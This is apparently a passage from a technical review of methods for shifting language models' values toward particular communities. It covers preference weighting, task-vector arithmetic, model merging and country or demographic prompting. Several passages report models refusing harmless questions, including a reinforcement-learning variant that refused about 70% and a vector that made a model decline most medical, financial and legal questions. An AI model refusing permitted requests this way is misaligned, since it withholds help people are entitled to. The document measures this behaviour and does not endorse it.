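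The second test set is also less "country-specific" than its name suggests. The general model got 40% of Canadian pairs wrong, 36% of South African pairs and 48% of Mexican pairs. If cultural distance from the United States explained the errors, the model should have done better on Canadian pairs than on South African ones. Oh and colleagues did not include American or British raters, so the model's error rate for the people it is supposed to represent is unknown. If that rate is also near 40%, most of the "country-specific" pairs reflect individual taste, rating errors or the general model's own mistakes. The researchers themselves say that the set is a measurement convenience and does not capture authentic cultural values.

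### Should strong disagreements count for less?

SCPO gives the least weight to the choices that most contradict the general model. Oh and colleagues defend this by arguing that a choice that contradicts a strong consensus is more likely to be a mistake, and that a model that learns from such choices may pick up extreme or biased views. They write that cultural alignment should not become a way to entrench harmful content "under the guise of representativeness".

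Some of their examples support this. The 5% of PRISM replies with the most extreme disagreement include an answer about slices of cheesecake that runs on into stray program code, and a remark that a political party is for white middle-aged people. They also tried the reverse weighting, which makes strong disagreements count for more, and accuracy on all pairs fell to 56.6%. That result is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because the weights had no upper limit. A single pair could count for as much as two hundred ordinary ones, so a few odd pairs could dominate the training.

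The objection to this weighting is that it protects the source community's values where the two communities differ most. Suppose a general model scores the secular reply to the Kenyan pupil's question three points above the religious one. Kenyan raters who pick the religious reply then each get a weight of 0.05, while those who pick the secular reply each get a weight of 1. If 80% of Kenyan raters pick the religious reply, a reward model fitted to the weighted choices will predict that only 17% do.

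This holds generally. Let $\Delta_T$ be the gap between two replies in the target community's reward and $\Delta_g$ the gap in the general model's. With many raters per pair, $T = 1$ and no filter, the weighted data lead to a fitted gap of

$$\Delta_{\text{fit}} = \Delta_T + \Delta_g$$

The weighting adds the general model's reward to the target community's reward, just as a KL penalty adds the source model's reward when a developer continues training from that model. The table is consistent with this, since the weighting-only model scores lowest of all the trained models on the pairs the general model got wrong.

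The filter distorts the data in the other direction. At $\tau = 0.5$ it discards every choice of the secular reply to the pupil's question, so the training data look the same whether 80% of Kenyans prefer the religious reply or 5% do. Combining the two steps partly offsets the errors, but there is no reason to expect the result to match what the raters wanted.

The case for down-weighting depends on how often raters make mistakes. The error rate can't be estimated from PRISM, because only one person rated each set of replies. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) gives a rough indication from another setting. Three annotators compared answers to engineering and cooking questions, 60 in each field, and agreed with one another 69% to 77% of the time. If all of that disagreement were error, each annotator would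 be wrong in about 13% to 19% of cases. The true error rate is probably lower, because some of the disagreement was surely honest difference of opinion, but questions about values may be harder to rate than questions about cooking.

Keeping only the labels that disagree with the general model can turn a moderate error rate into a high one. If the general model is right about 75 of a country's 100 true preferences and raters err 15% of the time, the filtered set will contain about 21 of the 25 real disagreements, along with 11 false ones caused by rater errors. The share of errors therefore rises from 15% of all labels to 35% of the filtered set.

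The choices that disagree most strongly with the general model are not necessarily the most likely errors. Oh and colleagues argue that if some choices are genuine and others are noise, a choice is less likely to be genuine the more it disagrees with the model. This is true if the target community's real preferences mostly follow the general model. Suppose 30% of choices are random, which gives an error rate of 15%. A choice to which the general model assigns a probability of 20% then has a 48% chance of being genuine, and one to which it assigns 0.2% has a 1% chance. But if 80% of the community holds the view in question, the chance is 79% in both cases. The argument therefore depends on the communities agreeing, which a developer adapting a model to another community has reason to doubt.

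The general model can also be wrong. A Canadian participant asked how to start learning Japanese at an advanced age. The general model gave a score of −1.5 to a reply that addressed the question, and 4.75 to one that began "I am 58 and have always wanted to learn a new language", as if the chatbot were the person asking. The participant preferred the first reply. At $T = 1$, SCPO gives this sensible correction a weight of 0.002.

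New Zealand provides some further evidence against steep down-weighting. The researchers got their best result there, 63.2% on all pairs, with the mildest weighting they tried, and they suggest that steeper down-weighting may discard useful information for that country.

Developers do need to guard against bad labels, but the raters' own behaviour is a better guide to them than a model built on the source community's preferences. PRISM records the score each participant gave each reply, and one Chilean participant scored two replies about cheating in exams 94 and 93. That preference deserves little weight, whatever the general model predicts. Asking several people from the community to rate the same pair is better still. If nine out of ten Kenyan raters pick the religious reply, error is not a plausible explanation. Whether a developer should act on a view that is both genuine and harmful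 is a separate question that weighting labels by disagreement cannot settle.

### Using signals that require few ratings

Many communities already leave a record of what they like. Forum members upvote, answer or ignore replies, and moderators delete some. *Density-Guided Response Optimization* (Gerard and Volkova, 2026) turns this record into preference data without asking anyone for ratings.

Their method converts every text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. For a new prompt, it finds the 150 most similar past prompts in the community and looks at the replies that the community accepted. A candidate reply $y$ then receives the score

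$$s(y) = \log \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} K\big(e(y),\, e(y_j)\big)$$

where $e$ is the embedding, $y_1, \dots, y_k$ are the accepted replies, and $K$ is a function that shrinks as two embeddings move apart. A reply that resembles many accepted ones scores high. The developer treats the higher-scoring of two replies as the preferred one and trains the model with DPO.

Gerard and Volkova checked the scores against votes in seven Reddit communities. The scores picked the reply that members had voted higher in 57% to 72% of pairs, depending on the community, compared with 65% to 80% for a reward model trained on human preferences. Accuracy was only 49% to 68% when replies were compared with a random sample from the whole community instead of with replies to similar prompts. The method needed little text, reaching 95% of its best accuracy with 50 pairs in a human resources forum and 1,450 in a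 history forum.

They then tuned a small model, Pythia-2.8B, for eating-disorder support groups and for Russian-language groups that document armed conflict. Three language models judged how relevant and authentic the replies were, after being compared with domain experts on 200 examples. The tuned model won 72% to 81% of comparisons against the untuned one, but only 54% to 58% against a model trained just to imitate the same community's posts. Most of the benefit therefore came from training on the community's text, and the preference signal added a little more.

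Acceptance on a forum is also a poor measure of what a community wants. Gerard and Volkova point out that it reflects active members, moderators and the platform's design, and leaves out people who only read or who have left. Coordinated voting can manipulate it. The scores were most accurate where voters agreed strongly, so they are least reliable on contested questions. In an eating-disorder group, a reply can sound authentic and still be dangerous. The researchers recommend using the method only to study communities unless the community consents and has some means of redress.

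Another way to save on ratings is to borrow them from other languages. Lin, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment*, look for a starting point from which a reward model can learn a new language's preferences quickly. Write $\phi$ for the reward model's weights and $L_\ell$ for its loss on language $\ell$. Ordinary training on several languages minimises the average of $L_\ell(\phi)$. Meta-learning minimises the average loss after one practice step on each language:

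$$\min_\phi \; \mathbb{E}_\ell \Big[ L_\ell\big(\phi - \alpha \nabla L_\ell(\phi)\big) \Big]$$

The term in brackets is the model's loss after a step of size $\alpha$ on that language's data. Training therefore favours weights that are easy to adapt over weights that already do well on every language. The developer then continues training from those weights on the target language's comparisons.

After training on 100 Indonesian comparisons, a 270-million-parameter Gemma 3 model won 48.7% of comparisons against the untrained model with ordinary RLHF and 82.1% with meta-learning, the largest gain in the study. In Slovak, the figures were nearly equal, at 76.2% and 77.3%. Lin and colleagues also applied meta-learning directly to DPO. With 100 French comparisons and a 7-billion-parameter model, DPO alone won 52.1%, ordinary training on several languages followed by DPO won 58.5%, and meta-learning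 won 59.9%. With 40,000 French comparisons, ordinary multilingual training did better than meta-learning, with 73.7% compared with 71.4%.

A developer still needs plenty of data from other languages. Training the meta-learned reward model for the larger language model took 16,000 comparisons from each of the other languages and 10 hours on one high-end GPU. Adapting the reward model to the new language then took 15 minutes.

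These win rates are very little evidence about values. The judge was another reward model, trained on the full version of the same preference dataset, and the opponent was a model that sometimes could not follow instructions in the target language. When a Romanian prompt asked for three marketing strategies, the untrained small model replied in English. Much of the improvement could come from simply learning to answer in Romanian. When the target was French, training on other Romance languages also gave no clearly different result from training on a mixture such as Vietnamese, Indonesian, Arabic and Hindi. One would expect this if the model mostly learns from the data what a competent answer looks like. Lin and colleagues warn that the method can carry the norms of well-resourced languages into others and "does not guarantee culturally appropriate or community-specific alignment". A developer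 could treat countries or communities as the tasks instead of languages, but Lin and colleagues did not test this.

A third option is to let a larger model supply the preferences. Karouzos and colleagues did this to adapt a model from summarising Reddit posts to summarising news. Training on the larger model's summaries gave a win rate of 83% against human-written ones, compared with 55% for training on the news summaries themselves. It also made the outputs less varied. A further problem for re-aiming is that the larger model's labels would pass on the values of its own source community.

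### When more comparisons do not help

Suppose a reply's reward has two parts, its general quality $q$ and a part $b\,v$, where $v$ measures how religious the reply is and $b$ how much the raters care about that. The Bradley-Terry probability depends on the difference

$$(q_1 - q_2) + b\,(v_1 - v_2)$$

If both replies are equally secular, the second term is zero, and a million such comparisons would reveal nothing about $b$.

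Zhang and colleagues built the Community Alignment dataset to address this problem, using the kind of deliberately varied replies that had worked in their tests on PRISM's prompts. More random sampling alone did not reliably widen the range of values in the replies.

The effect held across four ways of learning from preferences: placing ten examples in the prompt, fine-tuning on the preferred replies, DPO, and a form of reinforcement learning. All four failed to learn traditional or secular values effectively from PRISM's original replies, and all four did better with the diverse ones. The failure therefore comes from the data, not a particular algorithm. However, a language model chose the preferred replies in these experiments, always according to a single value. Real raters also care about accuracy, length and tone, so learning their values would probably take more comparisons.

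The Community Alignment dataset records human choices. Two-thirds of its comparisons are in languages other than English, and the typical annotator made 67 comparisons, compared with 19 in PRISM. At least ten people rated each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can distinguish a shared view from one person's mistake. Annotators also explained their choice in 44% of the comparisons.

This affects how to interpret SCPO's results, because the method was trained on PRISM's replies, which seldom differ in the values Zhang and colleagues studied. Its filter can select only from the disagreements that those replies allow raters to express. Oh and colleagues observe that the pairs their method emphasises often differ in tone, style or depth of explanation.

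*The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2026) raises the more basic concern that a model may have had too little cultural material to learn from after its initial training. The study used a language model to label 5.6 million texts from public training datasets for cultural content, such as local customs, festivals, values or stereotypes.

| Dataset | Use in training | Share with cultural content |
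|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | Initial training on web text | 65% |
| Dolci Instruct | Learning to follow instructions | 12% |
| UltraFeedback | Preference tuning | 18% |
| OpenThoughts | Learning to reason | 0.8% |
| PRISM | Preference tuning | 50% |
| Aya | Learning to follow instructions, written by a multilingual community | 68% |

Mathematics explains part of the drop in cultural content, since it makes up about 42% of the labelled Dolci texts and almost none of the web text. But the share of texts with cultural content also falls within subjects. In the humanities and arts, it was 88% for the web texts, 49% for Dolci and 36% for UltraFeedback. Adding languages increased the number of places covered but did not keep raising the overall share.

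The comparison exaggerates the decline somewhat. Sahu and colleagues labelled whole web documents but only the prompts in the later datasets, and a long document has more chances to mention something cultural. Their web sample also gave small languages far more weight than they have on the web. Human annotators often disagreed about what counts as cultural.

They conclude that developers cannot bring out cultural knowledge that the data did not contain, and report that adding their labels to training data improved scores on cultural benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues conclude instead that models have learned about other values but do not express them by default. The two groups may be describing different things. A model can easily affirm faith in general without having learned much about how a Kenyan Pentecostal and a Kenyan Muslim would each comfort a grieving friend. Preference data can make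 general affirmations of faith more common, but for replies that reflect these differences, the model may need training on more text from the community before people rate its answers.

*CARE* (2025) provides the most encouraging evidence for small, carefully collected preference sets. It gathered native speakers' judgments of replies to 3,490 culturally specific questions in Chinese, Arabic and Japanese. Tuning on these judgments improved several models' answers to such questions more than tuning on larger sets of generic preferences did. The models that already did well on cultural questions gained the most, as one would expect if preference tuning mainly draws out what a model has already learned. But the questions are mostly about cultural knowledge, and a model can learn to describe a custom correctly without adopting the outlook of the people who practise it.

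## Can values be moved by adding and subtracting model weights?

Correcting the reward still leaves a developer with a model to tune. Arithmetic on the weights avoids much of that work by reusing models that somebody has already trained. Write $\theta_0$ and $\theta_1$ for a model's weights before and after fine-tuning. As Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, explain, a developer can add the task vector $\tau$ to any model $\theta$ with the same architecture:

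$$\tau = \theta_1 - \theta_0, \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \lambda\tau$$

The mixing weight $\lambda$ sets how much of the vector is added to the original model. A value of 1 reproduces the fine-tuned model, a fraction gives a milder version of it, and a negative number moves the model the opposite way. In image recognition tests, a model with two task vectors added kept on average 98.9% of the accuracy of two specialised models. With eight vectors added, it kept 91.2%.

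Model merging combines the weights of several models into one without further training. Linear merging, the simplest kind, takes a weighted average. If all the models started from the same $\theta_0$, the average equals $\theta_0$ plus a fraction of each task vector, so it is task arithmetic with smaller steps. The shared start is important because, as *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) explains, models fine-tuned from it tend to lie in one region of good performance, and a straight line between them does not pass through weights that work badly.

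Adding weights is related to adding rewards, but only approximately. For a small change in the weights,

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\theta_0+\tau}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)} \;\approx\; \tau\cdot\nabla_\theta \log \pi_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)$$

The left side, multiplied by $\beta$, is the implicit reward. The right side multiplies each weight's change by that weight's effect on the reply's log-probability and adds up the results. Adding two small task vectors therefore adds their implicit rewards. With larger changes, the effect of one vector starts to depend on the other. This is one cause of interference, where combining vectors changes what each of them does.

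In the Kenyan pupil's case, the source model has rewards of (2, 0) for the secular and religious replies, and the ideal target model has (0, 1). If the approximation held, an equal average of the two models would have rewards of (1, 0.5) and give the secular reply 62% of the time, compared with 27% for the ideal target model. Merging the models therefore produces a compromise between the two communities, which may suit a mixed population but doesn't adapt the model to the target community.

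### Copying a model's alignment into another language

Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Chat Vector*, used task arithmetic to make chatbots in languages with little preference data. They started with Llama 2, which Meta had published both as a base model and as a chat version tuned on human preferences. They trained the base model further on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese text, subtracted the original base model's weights from the chat version's, and added the difference to the Chinese model:

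$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{Chinese}} + (\theta_{\text{chat}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

GPT-4 scored the models' answers to 80 translated questions on a ten-point scale. Huang and colleagues also measured how often the models gave unsafe replies to Chinese prompts about insults, crime and other subjects.

| Llama 2 13B, adapted to Traditional Chinese | Answer score | Unsafe replies, insults | Unsafe replies, crime |
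|---|---|---|---|
| Further training, then fine-tuning on about 80,000 examples | 6.13 | 66.0% | 37.5% |
| Further training, then the chat vector | 7.03 | 13.5% | 8.0% |
| Further training, fine-tuning, then the chat vector | 7.37 | 7.5% | 2.5% |
| Chat version, given the same further training and fine-tuning | 6.46 | 13.0% | 14.5% |

The chat vector cut the average toxicity score, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.16 to 0.07 on translated prompts that tend to provoke toxic text. Fine-tuning cut it to 0.09. A Korean model scored 6.08 with the vector and 4.15 with ordinary fine-tuning, but another Chinese model scored higher with fine-tuning alone (7.58) than with the vector alone (7.07).

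That Chinese model also showed interference. With the full chat vector, it replied in Chinese to only 20.9% of the safety prompts and often switched to English. Halving the vector brought nearly all the replies back into Chinese, but the answer score fell from 7.07 to 4.61 and unsafe replies about insults rose from 2.5% to 47.5%. Fine-tuning the model on Chinese examples before adding half the vector avoided both problems. Huang and colleagues used automatic judges for all these scores and did no human evaluation.

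The chat vector copies all of the source community's alignment, including which requests Llama 2's raters wanted refused. Nobody in Taiwan or Korea supplied a preference. Further training changes the base model but not the source reward. Suppose training on Swahili text raised the religious reply to the pupil's question from 50% to 70% in the base model. If we then added a chat vector with a source reward of 2 for the secular reply and 0 for the religious one, at $\beta = 1$, the resulting model would still give the secular reply 76% of the time.

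Ilharco and colleagues had tested a similar method on product reviews. To recognise praise and complaint in Yelp reviews without labelled Yelp examples, they took a vector trained on labelled Amazon reviews, added one trained on unlabelled Yelp text, and subtracted one trained on unlabelled Amazon text. A medium-sized model reached 93.0% accuracy, compared with 92.3% for training on Amazon labels alone and 93.4% for training on Yelp labels. Praise means much the same on both sites, so the Amazon labels were nearly right for Yelp. When two communities judge the same reply differently, the source community's labels are wrong for the target community, and adding unlabelled text from the target community does not correct them.

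Developers have since applied the method to other abilities. *Enhancing Japanese Large Language Models with Reasoning Vectors* (2025), for example, adds the task vector from another model's post-training to a Japanese model so that it reasons better.

### Why reversing a whole task vector fails

In *Geometry of Values*, Agarwal and Choudhury (2026) trained a small Llama model to put one moral value above another. They then subtracted the task vector from the base model to see whether this would install the opposite preference, but the resulting model produced incoherent text.

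Negating a task vector can reverse the instruction following that a model learned in fine-tuning, along with its preference. Suppose the first of two coordinates measures how well a model follows instructions and the second measures its preference between two values, with the base model at (0, 0). Fine-tuning teaches the model both to answer in the required format and what to prefer, so the task vector might be (3, 1). Adding its negative, (−3, −1), to the base model flips the preference but makes the model worse at following instructions than it was before.

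Two models trained on opposite preferences can be used to separate instruction following from the preference. Suppose one model has the vector (3, 1) and the other has (3, −1). Their average, (3, 0), represents instruction following alone. Subtracting that average from (3, 1) leaves (0, 1), the preference alone. The developer can then subtract (0, 1) from (3, 0) to get (3, −1), which gives a model that follows instructions and has the reversed preference.

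Plain negation does work in some cases. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on toxic internet comments and subtracted the resulting vector from the original model. Toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, and the model predicted ordinary text almost as well as before. GPT-2 could already write running text, so the vector probably contained little that the model needed. In *Inference Time LLM Alignment in Single and Multidomain Preference Spectrum*, Shahriar, Qi and colleagues (2024) trained a model that already followed instructions to prefer expert medical answers. Subtracting 1.2 times the resulting vector made the model favour declining to give medical advice in 84% of cases, up from none. In terms of the picture, both vectors were closer to (0, 1) than to (3, 1).

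Even then, subtracting a vector did not always produce the opposite behaviour. When Shahriar and colleagues subtracted a safety vector, the model became inconsistent but never fully unsafe. The medical vector also affected answers outside medicine. At the same setting, the model favoured declining 77% of financial questions and 74% of legal ones.

In *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing*, Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2025) separate the parts without training opposed models. They compare several task vectors layer by layer, treating the directions that all of them change as shared and the rest of each vector as unique to its task. Subtracting a whole toxicity vector lowered a language model's scores on general knowledge and reasoning, while subtracting only the unique part cut toxicity by 47% on one benchmark and preserved those scores. Subtracting rewards involved the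 same split, but here what counts as shared depends on which vectors the developer compares. If every available model had learned from American raters, their common secular outlook would count as shared, and subtracting only the unique part would leave it in place.

### Flipping one moral preference

Agarwal and Choudhury tested the repaired method on 12,000 moral dilemmas. These cover three conflicts, with 4,000 dilemmas for each: honesty against justice, justice against autonomy, and autonomy against honesty. In one, a teenager learns that a younger sibling has been lying about finishing homework and must either tell their parents or keep the secret and let the sibling try to improve. GPT-4o wrote the dilemmas, and a second language model corrected about a third of them. Google Translate then produced versions in Hindi, Arabic, Spanish and Chinese.

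The researchers used Llama 3.2 models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, both mostly chose whichever option came first. After fine-tuning on 3,200 dilemmas with a fixed ranking of the two values, they chose the option that matched the ranking more than 98% of the time on new dilemmas of the same kind, and more than 90% on 60 dilemmas written by people.

To reverse a preference, say honesty over justice, they took two models trained in opposite directions on a *different* conflict, such as justice against autonomy. The average of those two task vectors served as the instruction vector $\Delta_{\text{instr}}$. They removed from the honesty model's vector whatever pointed in that direction, called the rest $\Delta_{\text{pref}}$, and built the new model as

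$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_0 + \gamma_1\,\Delta_{\text{instr}} - \gamma_2\,\Delta_{\text{pref}}$$

The method is useful because it borrows the instruction vector from another conflict, so a developer can construct a justice-over-honesty model without having already trained one. Covering both directions of all three conflicts would normally take six trained models. This method takes four, an opposed pair for one conflict and one model for each of the other two.

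Agarwal and Choudhury report the results as a share of the accuracy that ordinary fine-tuning achieves. The reversed 1-billion-parameter models kept at least 93% of that accuracy on justice against autonomy, and at least 80% on the other two conflicts. The larger models kept at least 97% in every case except honesty against justice in Hindi, where the figure was as low as 85%. Fine-tuned accuracy was above 98%, so a share of 80% means about four in five choices were correct, compared with half for guessing. Results on the human-written dilemmas were similar.

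The method failed when the researchers tried to chain preferences. They combined the vector for honesty over justice with the one for justice over autonomy, which should have produced a model that puts honesty over autonomy. The resulting model's choices were close to random, however they weighted the two vectors.

The reason seems to be that the models learned a separate rule for each conflict instead of placing the values on a common scale. Agarwal and Choudhury found that the preference vectors were nearly perpendicular. If each value had its own direction in the weights, and these directions were perpendicular and equally long, the angle between "honesty minus justice" and "justice minus autonomy" would be 120°, because they would share the justice direction with opposite signs. Adding them would then cancel justice and leave "honesty minus autonomy". Because the vectors don't combine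 this way, a developer who knows how a community ranks two pairs of values can't derive the third ranking by adding vectors, and needs data on it.

The study provides little evidence about communities, because it used the same dilemmas in five languages, with the same ranking marked as correct, and included no raters from different societies. Agarwal and Choudhury describe the translations as tests of language transfer. The models also answered only with the letter of an option, so it is unknown whether a reversed model would give different advice in its own words.

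Reversal is also an odd model of how communities differ. Kenyan and American raters do not hold opposite views on everything, and where they disagree, the strength of their preferences matters as well as the direction. The weight $\gamma_2$ could in principle set that strength. The researchers chose both weights by trying many combinations on 400 held-out dilemmas for which they knew the right answers. A real target community's own raters would have to supply those answers.

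### Combining several preferences

Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, also train opposed models, but use the difference between them directly. They took a dataset in which people had marked the more helpful and the more harmless of two replies, and trained one model on the helpfulness choices and another on the same choices with the labels swapped. Subtracting the unhelpful model from the helpful one gives a helpfulness vector, and anything that both trainings taught equally cancels out. A harmlessness vector comes from a second pair. The developer adds both to the base model:

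$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \eta_1(\theta_{\text{helpful}} - \theta_{\text{unhelpful}}) + \eta_2(\theta_{\text{harmless}} - \theta_{\text{harmful}})$$

On Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o rated the preference-vector model 6.09 for helpfulness and 8.04 for harmlessness. Reward Soup, which tunes one model on each reward with reinforcement learning and averages their weights, scored 5.81 and 8.60. The preference-vector model refused 10% of harmless factual questions, and Reward Soup refused 19%. Training the four models used for the preference vectors took 4 hours, compared with 31 for Reward Soup. People who ranked answers from four methods also put the preference-vector model clearly first for helpfulness (a 78% win rate) but slightly behind Reward Soup for harmlessness (52% against 59%).

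The opposed models' task vectors were only partly opposite. Liang and colleagues measured cosines from −0.47 to −0.71 between them, where −1 would mean exact opposites. If the two vectors are equally long, their common part is 41% to 60% as long as their opposed part. The common part was small because these models could already follow instructions. In the (3, 1) example, the common part is three times as long as the opposed part, and the cosine is +0.8.

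Subtracting opposed models worked better than using only the "good" ones. On the 8B model, the harmlessness score from a separate preference model rose from 1.27 to 3.25. Part of that gain may come from making a larger change to the weights, because the difference between two nearly opposite vectors is almost twice as long as either vector.

Liang and colleagues found interference when they added vectors for psychological support and for honesty, by which they mean admitting the limits of one's knowledge. The table gives preference-model scores for Llama 3.2 3B, with each column on its own scale.

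| Vectors added | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Support | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | −2.27 | −4.57 | −1.58 |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | 1.39 | 3.59 | −1.92 | −1.17 |
| The same plus support | 1.04 | 2.91 | 6.49 | −1.86 |
| The same plus honesty | 2.27 | 3.37 | −2.60 | 0.35 |
| All four | 1.01 | 2.67 | 6.10 | −0.07 |

Adding the support vector made the model less honest than it was with no vectors. The four-vector model still did better than the base model on every score, but worse on each than the best smaller combination. A developer who combined vectors for religion, family and authority should expect similar side effects and would have to test for them.

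The training method also affects how consistent the vectors are. When the researchers repeated DPO training with different random seeds, the helpfulness vectors were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.999. With reinforcement learning, it was 0.26. A vector that changes this much with the random seed is a poor candidate for the single direction that represents a preference. The reinforcement-learning version also refused about 70% of harmless questions.

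Liang and colleagues set both mixing weights to 1 because scores on a validation set peaked near there. They call the choice of weights an open problem. Searching for good weights quickly takes longer as vectors are added. To control answers in medicine, finance and law separately, Shahriar and colleagues tried 21 values for each of three vectors, and testing all 9,261 combinations of weights took about 155 hours. They could make the desired behaviour dominant in all three fields for 22 of the 27 combinations of behaviours they wanted.

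### Merging models trained for different languages

The most practical recent work uses merging to add languages. In *Merge and Conquer*, Valero, Ribalta i Albado and colleagues (2026) trained base models on about 3.5 billion tokens each of Basque, Galician, Catalan and Spanish, then merged each with the instruction-tuned version of the same model. When a developer releases a better instruction-tuned version, a language community can merge again instead of repeating the training. The table compares the instruction-tuned model before and after an ordinary linear merge.

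| Model | Basque, language tests | Basque, following instructions | Spanish, language tests | Spanish, following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.3 to 58.4 | 40.2 to 40.0 | 68.2 to 68.9 | 63.8 to 50.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 44.1 to 55.8 | 54.1 to 43.4 | 64.0 to 65.9 | 80.7 to 66.8 |
| Qwen3 14B | 52.1 to 63.3 | 62.8 to 61.4 | 67.9 to 70.0 | 82.9 to 71.4 |

Basque, the language the models originally knew least, gained the most. Spanish gained almost nothing, and its instruction-following score fell by more than 10 points. An equal average keeps only half of each model's changes, including half of the instruction tuning, which probably explains some of the loss. Task arithmetic, which can add both changes in full, preserved instruction following on Qwen3 8B but did no better than averaging on Llama. Valero and colleagues conclude that no method is best everywhere. Mixing weights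 of 0.5 to 1 usually worked, but models merged with task arithmetic collapsed at weights of about 1.5 and above.

In *Improving Training Efficiency and Reducing Maintenance Costs via Language Specific Model Merging*, Dmonte, Gupta and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Llama model separately in English, German, French, Japanese and Chinese, then merged the results. To update one language, they retrained only that language's model and merged again, which cost $31.50 instead of $119.70. The merged models matched a jointly trained one in summarising and reasoning, but in judging the sentiment of English texts the score fell from 0.76 to 0.65, where 1 is perfect. Plain linear merging produced irrelevant output, so the team used methods designed to reduce interference.

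One of these methods, TIES, drops the smallest changes in each task vector and then looks for weights that the vectors change in opposite directions. If one vector raises a weight by 0.3 and another lowers it by 0.2, simple addition gives +0.1, while TIES discards the −0.2 and keeps +0.3. This makes sense when the conflict is an accident of training. Between two communities, though, the conflicting changes may reflect a real disagreement, and TIES would then keep the larger changes and discard the other community's.

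Pipatanakul, Taveekitworachai and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Language-Specific LLMs to a Reasoning Model in One Day*, found that the mixing weight need not be the same in every layer. They merged a Thai model, which replied in acceptable Thai 98.8% of the time, with a reasoning model that did so 19.0% of the time. Giving the reasoning model a weight of 75% in every layer produced acceptable Thai in 59.8% of replies. Gradually lowering that weight to 12.5% in the last third of the layers raised this to 87.6%, with little change in reasoning scores. The late layers evidently have a large effect on which language the model uses. Nobody has shown which layers a community's values depend on.

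None of these three studies tested values. *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (2024) came somewhat closer by merging models trained in different languages and measuring safety. Merging models tuned with DPO improved safety by 2.2% on average, but some merges lowered it by about 25% compared with a model trained on mixed data. Safety here means avoiding harmful output, and communities agree far more about that than about religion.

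### Few merging studies involve real communities

Researchers who work with real cultural data usually keep each culture's model separate instead of combining the weights. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) uses 22 country-specific versions of one Qwen model. For each country and dataset, the researchers trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights that changes the model's behaviour while the original weights stay fixed. *From Surveys to Narratives* (2025) also trains one adapter per culture and uses the one that matches the culture being tested. *CultureMERT* (2025) adds task vectors from different cultures together, but its models analyse music.

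Keeping the adapters separate makes sense if the developer knows which community a user belongs to. An adapter takes up little space, and merging the Kenyan one with the American one would shift the pupil's answer towards a compromise. But each adapter needs training data from its own community, which is the expense that weight arithmetic was supposed to reduce.

The country adapters would also make it easier to test the arithmetic properly, because adapters trained on the same frozen model are already task vectors. A researcher could use opposed adapters from one disagreement between two countries to isolate the instruction part, then reverse the source country's preference on another disagreement. Raters in the target country could compare the result with an adapter trained on their own choices. Published merging studies have tested languages, skills and artificial value rankings, but none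 has reported a test of this kind.

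## Can instructions or activation steering shift a model's values?

Writing an instruction is simpler than doing arithmetic on a model's weights. A developer can write in the system prompt (the text a model receives before the user's first message) that the users are pupils at Kenyan schools, and leave the model to infer how it should answer them.

### Naming the country

Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, tested this kind of instruction on eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 3.1 405B. Each model filled in a 24-question survey on work, family and authority, designed by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede. Each completed it 50 times with no country in the prompt and 50 times for each of China, France, India, Iran, Japan and the United States. The answers give scores on six dimensions, such as individualism, with a midpoint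 of 50. The distance between a model and a country is the sum of the gaps between their scores on the six dimensions.

Five of the eight models were closest to the United States when the prompt named no country. Naming the country brought seven of them closer to the six countries overall. DeepSeek-V3.1's total distance fell from 1,037 to 792, but its average gap was still 22 points per dimension. The eighth model, Llama 3.1, moved away from the named country in five of six cases, and its total distance grew by 27%.

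The results also depended on the country. Summed over all eight models, the distance fell by 22% for India, 19% for Japan, 17% for China and 13% for the United States, but rose by 4% for Iran and 14% for France. When the prompt named France, every model's answers were closer to the United States than to France. DeepSeek-V3.1's answers to that prompt were 209 points from France and 60 from the United States.

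Some answers look like caricature. Models prompted for Japan gave little importance to keeping time free for fun, less than real Japanese respondents did. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 changed their answers most from country to country, and Luther and Brown think both changed them too much.

Fifty answers from one model at a high randomness setting are not much like fifty people, and a model's survey answers are only indirect evidence of the advice it would give. Still, the study shows that a developer cannot assume naming a country will move a model towards that country's values.

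### Whom a demographic profile helps

A developer might instead describe the users by age, sex, race or education. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested such profiles on 23 open models. The models rated, on five-point scales, how offensive Reddit comments were, how polite workplace emails were and how intimate tweets were. The researchers compared each model's probabilities for the five ratings with the ratings that people in each group gave.

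Without a profile, the models matched White annotators better than Black or Asian ones on average, and college-educated annotators better than those with less education. For models tuned to follow instructions, adding a profile made almost no difference on average, but it brought them closer to White annotators and men and moved them away from Black annotators, Asian annotators and women. Models told to judge as a Black annotator matched Black annotators less well than models with no profile.

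The losses were largest for offensiveness. The table's first column shows how far each group's average rating was from the average of all annotators. The second shows how far the group's profile moved the instruction-tuned models' ratings. Both use a scale from 0 (not offensive) to 1 (very offensive).

| Group | Real difference from all annotators | Shift caused by the profile |
|---|---|---|
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
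| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |

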